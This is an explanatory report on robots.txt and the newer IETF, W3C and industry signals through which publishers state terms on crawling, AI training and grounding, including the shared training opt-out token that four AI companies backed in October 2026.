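# Standards for telling crawlers and AI agents a publisher's terms: robots.txt, the IETF, W3C and ISO

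## How an automated visitor learns a website's terms

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages in bulk without a person asking for each one. Search engines use crawlers to find pages for their indexes, and AI companies use them to gather material for training models. A user-triggered agent fetches a page because a person has just asked it for something, such as a summary of a news story. Publishers may welcome some of these visits, object to others, or want payment. Because no one is there to negotiate when a program arrives, publishers express their terms through signals, which are machine-readable statements about how others may access or use content.

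The oldest signal in wide use is robots.txt, a text file in which whoever controls the web server lists the parts of a site that crawlers may and may not fetch. It dates from 1994, long before anyone trained language models on web pages. Several groups now want to extend it or supply what it lacks, and three standards bodies are involved: the IETF, W3C and ISO.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet, including HTTP, the protocol browsers and crawlers use to request pages. It published the current robots.txt standard in 2022. Its AI Preferences working group, which drafts signals about AI uses, dates from about the start of 2025, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026).

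The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes specifications for the web, such as the CSS language for page layout. One of its community groups has written a protocol that lets publishers reserve their rights over automated analysis of their pages.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies that has published standards for things as different as screw threads and the PDF file format. Some of its standards are relevant here because they tie information to a work itself, wherever copies of it are.

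### From address to use

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article about a flood on its own site, at the path /news/flood, with a photograph by a freelancer. A crawler finds the address through a link on another page and at first has only that address. Engineers call the process of getting from the address to the terms that apply "policy discovery".

The crawler can look for the newspaper's terms before it requests the article. It replaces the path in the article's address with /robots.txt and requests that file, which the standard requires operators to keep at the top level of the site. This is the newspaper's only chance to state terms before the server sends any of the article. The crawler need not request the file again for every page. *RFC 9309*, the 2022 robots.txt standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, lets it keep a copy, normally for no more than 24 hours. A rule that the newspaper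 changes in the morning may therefore not reach some crawlers until the next day.

Next the crawler requests the article over HTTP, usually giving its own name. The server can refuse, ask for a login, or send the page. With the page, it sends header fields, which are lines of data about the content that a browser does not display. The newspaper can put its terms there too. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), an IETF working draft, proposes a field named Content-Usage for them. A crawler that never requested robots.txt would still receive this header, but only along with the article.

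A publisher can also put its terms in the page's HTML, using tags that readers never see, or inside the photograph, which is a separate file. Terms inside the photograph stay with it when someone copies it to another site, an advantage over terms in a file on the newspaper's server. But Illyes and Thomson point out that each type of content might need its own method, and that plain text has no standard place for such data.

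The crawler then stores what it has collected, which can be used in different ways. Google divides its search engine's work into crawling, which discovers and downloads pages; indexing, which analyses and stores them; and serving, which matches them to people's queries. The same stored article could also be used for training, which changes a model's internal parameters, or for grounding, where a system retrieves the article and gives it to a model when the model answers a question. Cardillo (2026), who has proposed a separate policy file for AI systems, also lists caching for later reference and scraping for data analysis.

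By this stage the newspaper has almost no way to change the terms that apply to the copy. Suppose the crawler collects the article on Monday, and on Wednesday the newspaper adds a refusal of training. Under the rule that Illyes and Thomson propose, Monday's terms still apply to that copy until the crawler has read the new file and fetched the article again. A registry of preferences, keyed to identifiers for individual works, could fill some of the gap because a company could check it at any time, including the day it starts a training run. The draft describes the idea but does not define such a registry.

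A user-triggered agent takes fewer steps. When someone asks a question, the agent requests the article and passes the text almost directly to the model that writes the reply. An agent that requests the page without first fetching robots.txt would receive the header and the tags but miss anything that the newspaper had put only in robots.txt.

### Fetching and use

Koster designed robots.txt to control crawling. An Allow or Disallow line governs whether a crawler may fetch a path, and the standard has no line for what happens to the page afterwards. Illyes, who works at Google and is an author of both the standard and the newer draft, said in a Google video that robots.txt covers crawling but not how anyone uses the content. Southern (2026) reported his remarks on 22 October in *Google's Illyes*.

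The limitation matters when the newspaper wants its flood article in search results but not in training data. If it disallows all crawlers, search engines cannot fetch the article. If it allows them all, it gives no indication of its view on training. A rule about fetching cannot express "index this but do not train on it", because that instruction distinguishes between two uses of the same copy.

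Publishers have got around this by using crawlers' names as a stand-in for uses. The Japanese site AI観測ラボ, in *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), gives the example of OpenAI, which collects training material as GPTBot and pages for ChatGPT's search as OAI-SearchBot. The newspaper can refuse GPTBot and admit OAI-SearchBot, which comes close to stating the terms it wanted. This works only if the company runs a separate crawler for each purpose and the newspaper knows all the names. OpenAI acknowledged the second problem in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* (30 October 2026), which said that operators had to keep separate rules for each provider.

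Google-Extended works differently. It is a policy token, a name that goes where a crawler's name would go in robots.txt but refers to a use. No crawler has that name, and Google's ordinary crawlers collect the newspaper's article. According to Rijo (2026), *Explaining Google-Extended*, a rule under the token determines whether Google may use the article to train its Gemini models and to ground answers in Gemini Apps and in Vertex AI, its service for developers. The token does not affect AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI-written answers within Google Search. The newspaper can therefore refuse these uses and stay in search, but it cannot use this token to ask for a link without a summary.

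The IETF draft separates the two matters openly. A robots.txt file under its proposal could read:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The first line applies to every crawler, the second allows them to fetch the whole site, and the third is a request not to train generative AI on what they fetch. Illyes and Thomson describe this as a "two-stage arrangement" of acquisition and usage.

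Under the draft, a usage preference applies only to pages that a crawler may fetch, and a Disallow line implies no preference. A newspaper that disallows /news/flood has therefore stated no preference about training. This does no harm as long as the only copy is on the newspaper's own server. But if a partner site republishes the article, a crawler can collect it there, and the newspaper's Disallow line doesn't apply to that copy.

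### Blocking, asking, reserving and licensing

People often use "blocking AI" to mean any of four acts, which would have quite different results if the newspaper applied them to the flood article.

The newspaper could control access. The server would demand a password, and a crawler without one would get an error code instead of the article. This is the only one of the four that works without the cooperation of the crawler's operator. Robots.txt does not control access, although many people assume that it does. Koster and colleagues write that its rules "are not a form of access authorization" and send website operators who want real control to measures such as HTTP authentication, the protocol's own password mechanism. They also warn that the file is public, so a website operator who lists a private folder under Disallow has published its location. Access control also has drawbacks for the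 newspaper. A login wall keeps out search engines unless the server makes exceptions for them, and if the server recognizes them only by the name a crawler gives, another program can get in by giving the same name. The wall also has no effect on copies that have already left the site.

The newspaper could instead state a preference, in which case the crawler gets the full article along with a notice that the newspaper would rather nobody trained on it. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, the companion to the Illyes and Thomson draft, state that whoever receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it and that preferences are not a security mechanism. A preference carries more weight when something else backs it, such as a company's promise to follow it. OpenAI, for example, has committed to honour a shared training signal, though it calls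 the commitment voluntary.

The same line in a file could be a binding rights reservation for a company in Paris and only a request for a company elsewhere, depending on which law applies. In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. If training counts as such mining and the newspaper's line counts as a reservation, a company that trains on the article within the EU loses the benefit of the exception and needs permission or another legal ground. Keller and Thomson intend their vocabulary for use both where a preference creates legal obligations and where it does not.

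A licence, by contrast, gives permission to a company that accepts its terms. The newspaper might offer the article for training at a price, or for use in AI answers that credit it and link to it. A company that ignores the offer has the same legal rights and obligations as before. The offer has more force when the newspaper has also blocked access or reserved its rights, since a company that can lawfully take the article for nothing has little reason to pay. A licence can also sit beside a general refusal. If the newspaper asks everyone not to train on the article but has signed a contract allowing one AI company to do so, Keller and Thomson expect the contract to prevail for that company, unless its terms provide otherwise.

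### Whose terms they are

The newspaper may own the copyright in the text of the flood article, but the freelancer owns the copyright in the photograph. That makes the freelancer the photograph's rights holder, wherever copies appear. The freelancer does not control the newspaper's server and cannot edit its robots.txt. The newspaper may have a licence to print the picture but no authority to decide whether others may train AI models on it.

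A crawler cannot detect any of this from the site's file. Keller and Thomson caution that preferences in robots.txt imply only that they came from a server, and that a reader should assume nothing more about their source unless the method of attachment identifies the party. This matters most for reservations, because the EU rule gives the power to reserve to the rights holder. It also matters for permissions. When a partner site republishes the article under a file that allows training, the permission comes from the partner, and the newspaper may never have agreed to it.

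Signals inside the photograph or in a registry would serve the freelancer better, because neither depends on the server's owner. They also make conflicts more likely, for example when the freelancer refuses training in the image file while the newspaper allows it in robots.txt. Keller and Thomson propose that any refusal should outweigh any permission unless something else resolves the conflict. Their September 2026 draft carries a notice that it does not reflect the working group's consensus.

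### What a scheme has to settle

A signal is useful to the newspaper only if its designers have settled where a program finds it, what its words mean, and what happens after the program reads it. The IETF working group covers the first two in separate drafts. Illyes and Thomson's draft specifies how a signal is attached to content, and Keller and Thomson's defines the vocabulary, an agreed list of uses that a signal can allow or refuse. Both drafts leave the consequences to law, contracts and the choices of whoever runs the crawler.

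A scheme can fail at any one of these places even if the others work. If the freelancer writes a clear refusal into the photograph's data but a company's crawler reads only robots.txt, the company won't learn of it. Failures of vocabulary are harder to notice. The newspaper may tell every crawler that it allows "search", meaning a headline and a link, while a search company takes the word to include an AI-written summary that leaves readers no reason to click. Keller and Thomson's definition matches the newspaper's meaning because it excludes summaries, but it doesn't bind anyone who hasn't adopted it. The group has found such boundaries hard to draw. Cooper reported in November 2026 that it had made progress on training, had mostly and provisionally agreed on search, and was still arguing over the broader category that includes grounding.

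Companies that support the same signal can still apply it differently. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a shared policy token against training. Kelley had proposed the token in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, where it had no formal standing. OpenAI described the signal as concerning content for "foundational generative AI training". According to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), Google will also apply the token to grounding in Gemini. If the newspaper adopts the token to keep the flood article out of training data, it will also withdraw the article from Gemini's grounded answers.

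## Why separate schemes for each publisher or company fall short

A publisher can state its terms without a standards body. The newspaper with the flood article could devise its own file format and leave crawler operators to work out how to read it. Or it could write a separate rule for each AI company, using whatever control that company provides, as many publishers have done since 2023. The argument for a shared standard is that both arrangements demand more work than people will do. When people skip that work, publishers end up with terms that nobody reads or that mean something the publishers did not intend.

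Terms have to pass between many publishers and many crawlers, and each format that a publisher writes or a crawler reads takes work to support. The work never ends because new publishers and crawlers keep arriving. Usually no one can make a publisher update its file or make a company write software for an obscure format, so both will stop when the effort exceeds what they gain.

### Counting the work

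In a hypothetical market of 1,000 publishers and 50 crawlers, if every publisher has its own format, each crawler's operator has to support 1,000 formats, which takes 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 implementations to read them. If everyone uses one format, each publisher has to implement writing it and each operator has to implement reading it, for 1,000 + 50 = 1,050 implementations. A 51st crawler adds 1,000 implementations if the formats are separate and one if the format is shared.

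Rules tied to individual companies shift the burden onto publishers. If 50 operators each have their own control, 1,000 publishers must write 50,000 rules between them. When a 51st crawler appears, all 1,000 publishers have to learn that it exists and edit their files. Until they do, it can fetch everything, because robots.txt permits whatever no rule forbids. A publisher could block all crawlers and list exceptions, but that would also block every new search engine.

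That sum is too high, since nobody expects a thousand formats. If there were five and each publisher picked one, the 50 operators would need 250 readers. With the publishers' 1,000 files, the total would be 1,250, not much more than the 1,050 needed with a single format. The work of building readers is therefore a good reason to have few formats but a weak reason to have exactly one. However, a publisher rarely knows which formats a given crawler reads. To be safe, it would have to write all five, which would raise the total to 5,000 + 250 = 5,250, and its files might contradict each other. Such contradictions seem rare so far. Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues studied about four million domains in *From robots.txt to ai.txt* and found few conflicts between robots.txt and ai.txt, a newer permissions file.

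A common format also helps only if both publishers and crawler operators adopt it. Many site owners now publish llms.txt, a file that describes a site for language models. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, cites a study of 137,210 domains by the marketing-software company Ahrefs. The study found that 28% of the domains had the file, and that 97% of those files never received a request from any program.

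### A control for each company

OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, as Liu, Luo and colleagues recount in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), and publishers could refuse it by name. In September, Microsoft gave new meanings to two page tags that publishers could already use to control how Bing handled their pages, instead of naming a crawler. Google introduced Google-Extended that autumn. Each company designed a control for its own products, and the controls are not equivalent.

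| Company | Control | Where it goes | What a publisher refuses with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | robots.txt | Fetching pages for training |
| Google | Google-Extended | robots.txt | Training Gemini, and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI |
| Microsoft | NOCACHE | Page tag | Display in Bing Chat, or training, beyond the address, title and snippet |
| Microsoft | NOARCHIVE | Page tag | Any appearance in Bing Chat, and training |

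Suppose the newspaper had wanted AI products to answer questions from its articles, with a link, but had not wanted companies to train models on them. OpenAI's crawler names allowed this once the company had a separate name for its search crawler. Google-Extended did not, because it covers both uses. With Microsoft, NOCACHE would have kept the articles in Bing Chat, the company's AI assistant at the time, but left Microsoft free to train on their titles and snippets. NOARCHIVE would have stopped the training but also removed the articles from Bing Chat.

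Microsoft's tags could also have effects publishers didn't intend. A page with both NOCACHE and NOARCHIVE got the weaker NOCACHE treatment, although a publisher might expect using both to be stricter. Many paywalled sites already used NOARCHIVE, so the tag's new meaning kept them out of Bing Chat without their choosing it. Microsoft advised them to add NOCACHE if they wanted people to find their articles there.

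The number of names then grew. Liu and colleagues listed 24, three of which (Google-Extended, Applebot-Extended and Webzio-Extended) did not belong to any crawler. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had separate names for training, for search and for fetching a page at a user's request. Separate names let publishers be more exact but give them more rules to maintain. In 2023 Microsoft said it was working with the industry on future AI standards and would allow reasonable time to move to them. In 2026 it was one of the four companies that backed the shared token against training.

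### What sites write in robots.txt

Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that 94% of 12 million websites had a robots.txt file with at least one directive in July 2025. Far fewer mention AI. Mehri and colleagues, who sell measurements of visibility in AI answers, drew a random sample of 600 startup companies' sites and got a clear result from 569 of them on 7 October 2026. Of these, 82.1% named no AI crawler, and only 18 sites refused a training crawler. Most startups want people to find them, so they may have chosen not to restrict AI crawlers.

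News publishers have more to protect, and their robots.txt files list more AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of 3,179 news sites that a rating service considers reliable. By May 2025, 60.0% of the sites refused at least one AI crawler outright, and the sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers.

Even these sites lagged behind the crawlers. In May 2024, 52.8% refused GPTBot but only 6.5% refused ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler. More of them refused anthropic-ai (11.1%) and Claude-Web (9.9%), two names that Liu and colleagues class as undocumented. A year later, 42.2% refused ClaudeBot, still slightly fewer than the 43.6% that refused anthropic-ai, which Mehri and colleagues call a legacy name. The later rise suggests that many publishers hadn't heard of ClaudeBot in 2024, though some may have objected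 only to OpenAI. By the time they refused ClaudeBot, they could no longer withhold anything it had already collected.

Lists of crawlers also go out of date because the traffic changes. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* (2025) compares AI crawling in May 2024 and May 2025. The share of ByteDance's Bytespider fell from 42% to 7%, GPTBot's rose from 5% to 30%, and Meta-ExternalAgent, a new entry, took 19%. A publisher that copied the busiest names into its file in May 2024 would have missed Meta-ExternalAgent.

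Servers that refuse requests have the same weakness. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) describes a test of the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2026. Servers refused declared AI agents on 17.7% to 27.8% of testable sites, depending on the name the agent gave, but refused an unknown research bot on only 5.7%. They refused some search crawlers' names about as often as those of AI agents, so recognition of the name seems to matter more than a connection with AI.

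People make errors both in writing crawler rules and in reading them. Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, collected 582,281 robots.txt files from a list of sites dated April 2024. They found 5,880 conflicts between a site's rules for an AI company's own crawler and its rules for CCBot, which gathers the Common Crawl archive that many AI developers train on. A newspaper that blocks GPTBot but allows CCBot may therefore still end up in training data. Liu and colleagues estimated that the software an earlier study used to read the rules had an error rate of about 10%, a fault the earlier team has since corrected. If researchers can misread a published format that often, a company that had to read a thousand private ones would probably do worse.

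Other rules stay in place after they stop serving a purpose. The IETF mailing list message *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* describes a rule that kept robots away from public domain material on the Library of Congress website. The rule did not reflect the library's policy, but a deputy librarian could not get anyone to remove it. A shared vocabulary would not have helped, because the problem was who controlled the file.

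Many site owners don't write their own robots.txt file. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3,445,751 sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share of sites refusing AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Of the sites that refused by naming crawlers, 20% to 42%, depending on the country, named only one operator's crawlers.

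In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, however, a single template from the online shop platform Shoptet produced 78% and 70% of all refusals. Unless a shop owner changes the setting, Shoptet writes this line into the shop's robots.txt:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

The terms come from Content Signals, a vocabulary introduced in 2025 by Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites. The line names no company, so Shoptet doesn't need to update it when a new crawler appears.

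Platforms like this reduce the total work, because one company does it for thousands of publishers. But most publishers do little unprompted. Refusals that vendors set by default covered 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while at most 2.1% of sites used settings that owners had to switch on. Lack of interest doesn't fully explain the difference. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, three quarters of those said they would probably use it. Most of the 1,182 artists' sites in the same study were with hosts that don't let customers edit the file.

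### Agreeing on what the words mean

A publisher with a private format can still call its terms "machine readable". Vaughan (2026), in *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression*, argues that the phrase runs together five properties that a set of terms can have or lack separately:

- Terms are parseable if every program that follows the rules of the format extracts the same structure from them.
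- They are interpretable if a published vocabulary fixes what each element means.
- They are discoverable if a program can find them from the content's address by a general method.
- They are actionable if they give a definite answer about what the program is about to do. "Training forbidden" settles the matter for a company about to train and leaves it open for one about to index.
- They are verifiable if a program can confirm that they came from someone with authority over the content and that nobody has altered them.

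If the newspaper pastes its legal terms into a structured data file, a program can parse the file but gets only a block of prose. If it invents a field called "may_train", the program can read the field and its value, but the field doesn't specify whether training includes, for example, adjusting an existing model. The newspaper could publish a definition, but every crawler's operator would then have to study it, which brings back the 50,000 readings. Avoiding most of that work requires shared definitions as well as a shared format.

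Vaughan does not set a minimum number of the five properties that a signal must have. No mechanism in use provides all five, so a company could otherwise cite a missing property as a reason to ignore any signal. The text is an individual Internet-Draft dated 24 July 2026 and has no formal standing at the IETF. Vaughan works for the Common Crawl Foundation, which runs a crawler and so benefits from signals that take few resources to read, though anyone can apply the definitions.

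Keller (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the schemes themselves in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, a January paper for the European think tank Open Future. Keller calls the lack of a shared vocabulary a structural risk, because publishers and developers must rely on separate schemes that are easy to misread and that companies may apply too strictly or too loosely. Keller also edits the IETF's vocabulary draft, and so has a stake in a shared vocabulary as the solution.

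The paper compares eight vocabularies, counting two versions of the IETF draft. All but one have a category for AI training. Almost all have one for search, but they define search differently. They differ even more on content that a model receives when it answers a question. Translating directly between all eight would take 28 mappings, one for each pair, while translating each into a common vocabulary would take eight.

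The schemes reflect different laws, technical designs and business interests, and Keller thinks attempts to merge them into a single protocol would fail. Keller's approach would let publishers keep attaching signals in several ways, as long as the words had the same meaning in each. A crawler's operator would still need a reader for each format, so the saving would be less than the 1,050 in the arithmetic. But the operator would avoid the harder job of working out what each publisher meant.

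Without an agreed vocabulary, companies supply their own. Really Simple Licensing, a scheme through which publishers offer machine-readable licences, based its first list of uses in mid-2025 on the IETF draft, but by September its designers had replaced those terms with Cloudflare's. Keller expected Cloudflare's Content Signals to become a de facto standard, because a company that handles so much web traffic can spread its terms faster than a standards body can agree on any. Lawenda's figures are consistent with this in Czechia and Slovakia, where Content Signals accounted for 81% and 75% of refusals. One company's vocabulary can also solve the coordination problem, but Keller objects that the company controls it and that the schemes built on it take little account of readers and researchers.

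Private schemes can also disappear. Spawning ran a registry of works whose owners refused to allow AI training on them, and it promoted a permissions file called ai.txt. The company apparently shut down in summer 2025, and both schemes ended. In June 2026 Cardillo proposed a different policy file, also called ai.txt.

### Could AI models read the terms instead?

The 50,000 readings matter less if they cost almost nothing. A capable model can read terms in any style, so publishers could write theirs however they liked. Lawenda's study offers some evidence that this would work. A language model labelled 300 sites without seeing the output of a rule-based classifier, and the two agreed on whether the site refused AI training for 299 of them. Working out what a page of legal terms permits is harder.

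Vaughan argues that companies must not rely on models to read publishers' terms. Models sometimes invent things, crawlers visit too many sites to interpret each one's terms before fetching, and someone could plant wording that steers a model towards a permissive reading. Cost and accuracy will matter less as models improve, and a company need not reread a site's terms for every page. But better models will not make vague terms precise. Vaughan's example is a condition that use must be "fair". Careful readers can disagree about what that means, and the newspaper would never learn how each of the 50 companies had understood it. If the term were defined, both sides could check a use against the definition.

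Models may be more useful to the publisher. The newspaper could have a model translate its terms into a shared format, then check the result and publish it. That would take 1,000 readings instead of 50,000, and the people who wrote the terms could correct mistakes.

Refusals written in prose are also rare. Lawenda estimated from samples of terms pages that between 0.005% and 0.092% of reachable sites refused mining or training on those pages. In Germany, counting refusals that appear only on terms pages would add about 5% to the total. German courts have considered whether prose counts legally as a reservation.

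Critics of AI preference signals also see a danger in site-by-site terms. In *AI Preferences Signaling*, Badii, Bailey and Levy (2025) write that courts sometimes expect an archive to parse the terms of service of every site it copies. They say enforcing such a duty would make it impossible to run the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. Bailey works for the Internet Archive.

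### Private deals and finer distinctions

Large publishers can sign contracts, which settle price, credit and purpose in more detail than a signal can. Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 popular sites and found that 484 removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to companies with announced OpenAI deals, including Condé Nast and Stack Exchange. But if every publisher negotiated with every company, there would again be 50,000 negotiations, and each contract would cost far more than reading a publisher's terms. Even a publisher with several deals needs a way to tell its terms to the companies it hasn't signed with.

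Negotiation also favours publishers that can already protect their own interests. In Lawenda's data, 31.3% of the 131 German sites in the worldwide top 10,000 refused AI training, compared with 0.70% of German sites overall.

A common vocabulary may also be too coarse to express what each rights holder wants. An illustrator might let a university, but not a company that sells images, train on her drawings. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) describes the present choice as binary, with rights holders either consenting to all future uses of a model or missing out on its possible benefits. Keller accepts some loss of detail and prefers a few terms that everyone understands to a complete list that only one system uses.

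Developers could not honour every distinction anyway. Badii and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model cannot ignore part of its training data whenever someone uses the model commercially. Publishers also make little use of the detail that robots.txt offers, such as rules for single folders. When the news sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' study named an AI crawler, they disallowed the whole site in 98.4% of cases. The illustrator would still need a licence to set more detailed terms.

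### Effects on readers and researchers

Badii and colleagues mainly object to standardizing broad refusals at all. A website operator can refuse uses it has no legal right to control, such as analysis that a copyright exception permits or the reuse of public domain texts. Anyone can publish such a refusal in seconds, and no court reviews it before programs act on it. Large companies have lawyers who can judge whether a refusal has any legal force, but a researcher or a small developer may just avoid the site. Blind readers could lose a tool that describes pages to them if its maker treats a ban on AI processing as binding.

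Badii and colleagues wrote this as an Internet-Draft for the AI Preferences group in November 2025 and let it expire on 30 May 2026 without a revision. One of their concerns is that platforms will choose restrictive settings for small sites that might have preferred to share. Lawenda's findings on defaults support this, since Shoptet's customers refuse training unless they change the setting.

Much of the harm they describe, though, already happens without a standard. In their own example, some US government sites shut out a government web archive in 2024 through defences against robots, not preference signals. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) argues that website owners resort to blanket blocking and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, because they have no way to specify what agents may do. These measures also obstruct accessibility tools. A site that can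 refuse AI training specifically has less reason to block all automated access.

The objection is therefore mostly about how the vocabulary is worded. Badii and colleagues want narrow definitions that people without legal or technical training can understand, and they want people to remain free to use ordinary tools for lawful purposes regardless of a site's preferences. Keller similarly wants the vocabulary to acknowledge copyright exceptions and leave enforcement to other mechanisms. They differ over breadth. Keller's original proposal included a category for all text and data mining, while Badii and colleagues fear that a refusal of all automated processing would catch spam filters and page-description tools. A refusal limited to training generative models would not affect those tools.

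## robots.txt and the shared training opt-out of October 2026

The shared training opt-out is a token in an ordinary robots.txt file, so its effect depends on how crawlers already read that file. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, and for 28 years most parties followed it although no standards body had approved it. In September 2022 the IETF published it as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, which added a formal grammar and instructions for handling errors and caching.

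### How a crawler reads the file

A robots.txt file covers one host. If a newspaper serves its articles from www.paper.example and its photographs from images.paper.example, it needs a file on each. The standard specifies how a crawler should act on each kind of response it can get when it requests the file.

| Server's response | What the crawler does |
|---|---|
| The file | Follows every line it can parse |
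| A redirect to another address | Should follow at least five in a row, then apply the rules to the original host |
| An error from 400 to 499, such as "not found" | May fetch anything on the host |
| An error from 500 to 599, or a network failure | Must treat the whole host as disallowed |

A crawler may fetch any page if the newspaper has no robots.txt, since there are no rules to break, but it has to stay out if the server has crashed, since there may be rules it can't read. After a long failure (the standard suggests 30 days), the crawler may treat the file as missing or go on using an old copy. The 400 range also includes 403, "forbidden", so if a newspaper's firewall answers a crawler's request for robots.txt with a 403, the standard allows that crawler to fetch any page it can reach.

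Once it has the file, the crawler looks for the group of rules that applies to it. A group starts with one or more User-Agent lines, each giving a crawler's name, called a user-agent token, followed by Allow and Disallow lines. The crawler ignores case when matching its name and combines all the groups that name it. If no group names it, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, and if there is no such group, no rules apply.

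Within its group, the crawler compares the page's path with the path in each rule, character by character from the start. It follows the longest matching rule, wherever that rule appears in the group. If an Allow and a Disallow line match equally well, it should follow the Allow line. If no rule matches, it may fetch the page. Paths are case-sensitive, so a rule for /News/ has no effect on /news/flood.

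Suppose the newspaper publishes this file:

```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/flood-1953/

User-Agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /news/
Allow: /news/press/
```

Googlebot, Google's search crawler, has no group of its own and uses the first one. GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, uses the second.

| Page | Googlebot | GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| /news/flood | May fetch: no rule matches | May not: /news/ matches |
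| /news/press/launch | May fetch: no rule matches | May fetch: /news/press/ is longer than /news/ |
| /archive/strike-1984 | May not: /archive/ matches | May fetch: no rule matches |
| /archive/flood-1953/map | May fetch: /archive/flood-1953/ is longer than /archive/ | May fetch: no rule matches |

The newspaper probably did not want the result in the third row. Its general group closes the archive to all crawlers, but the file still allows GPTBot in, because a crawler with its own group ignores the general one. To keep GPTBot out, the newspaper has to repeat the archive rule in the second group and in any other group for a named crawler. It can put several User-Agent lines above one set of rules for crawlers it wants to treat alike.

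### A name that stands for a use

*The case for the robots exclusion protocol*, a 2024 paper for an IETF workshop, described two ways to put AI preferences into robots.txt. A site might add a new rule called "disallow-ai", or it might put a category such as "SEARCH" or "GENAI" on the User-Agent line, where a crawler's name would normally go.

The AI Preferences working group took the first route with the Content-Usage line in Illyes and Thomson's draft. The line can also include a path, as the formal grammar in an earlier version, *AI Preference Attachment* (IETF, 2025), shows: "Content-Usage: /archive/ train-ai=n". But existing software doesn't support the line. Google's parser, for example, discards any line it does not recognize, according to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. Crawler operators would have to change their parsers before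 the preference had any effect.

Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, took the second route in the individual draft of 30 October 2026. Unlike the workshop paper's categories, which would address a class of crawlers, Kelley's policy token addresses a use, whichever crawler collected the page. The draft introduces no new directives and no new grammar. Its example, which Rijo reproduces, is an ordinary group:

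```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The matching works as before. The newspaper's flood article matches only the first rule, so the newspaper has asked companies not to train on it. An image at /press-kit/logo.png matches both rules, and the Allow rule applies because it is longer. Allow has a stronger meaning here than it does for a crawler, because the draft treats it as "a preference in favor" of training on the press kit, not just as the absence of an objection.

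The token "__usage_ai-training" contains only letters, hyphens and underscores because RFC 9309 permits no other characters in a user-agent token. Some parsers match names loosely, and Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, explains that the double underscore makes an accidental match unlikely. A parser that doesn't recognize the token skips the group, as it would skip one for an unfamiliar crawler.

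Cooper calls this compatibility the key value of the approach, because many crawlers already in operation could read the preference sooner than they could read a new kind of line. A company can use its existing parser to check whether "__usage_ai-training" may fetch a page, then treat the result as the site's preference on training.

The company also has to check first whether the robots.txt file contains a group for the policy token. Under RFC 9309, a name with no group of its own falls back to the asterisk group, but Kelley's draft forbids that for the policy token. An unmodified parser would therefore return the wrong answer for any site that had not adopted the token.

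The fallback would have given old files a meaning their owners never intended. If the asterisk group applied to the token, a site that closes only its login pages to all crawlers would seem to favour training on everything else. A site that disallows all crawlers to save bandwidth would seem to have refused training, which its owner may never have considered. Since most sites already have a robots.txt file, such misreadings would have been very common.

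The drawback is that every site starts with no preference. Kelley told the working group's mailing list that a file without the group expresses none, so no robots.txt published before the draft expresses one. Even if the newspaper has blocked 15 AI crawlers by name and disallowed everything else under the asterisk, it will have no shared training preference until it adds the three or four lines. A rule for one company also doesn't apply to the others. Kessler notes that a site that has refused Google-Extended has not opted out at OpenAI or Microsoft.

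Sasson notes that the token covers only how a page is used, so a training crawler whose operator respects it can still request the page. If the newspaper objects to the load on its server, or does not want OpenAI to hold a copy, it still needs a Disallow line for GPTBot or a block at the server. Kessler concludes that a supplier's assurance that it respects robots.txt no longer establishes whether a company buying its web data may train on the pages.

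### What the four companies promised

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI published their commitments on 30 October, the day Kelley submitted the draft. Anthropic's commitment was in Kelley's message to the mailing list.

| Company | Start of support | What the token will cover | Older controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Training of Gemini models, and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI, unless the site has a rule for Google-Extended | Google-Extended stays and overrides the token |
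| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training only; grounding gets its own preference | NOARCHIVE and NOCACHE stop counting as AI controls on 1 March 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" | Rules for its crawlers, such as GPTBot, stay |
| Anthropic | No date; work had begun by 30 October 2026 | Training, as in Kelley's draft | Rules for ClaudeBot apply at least until support starts |

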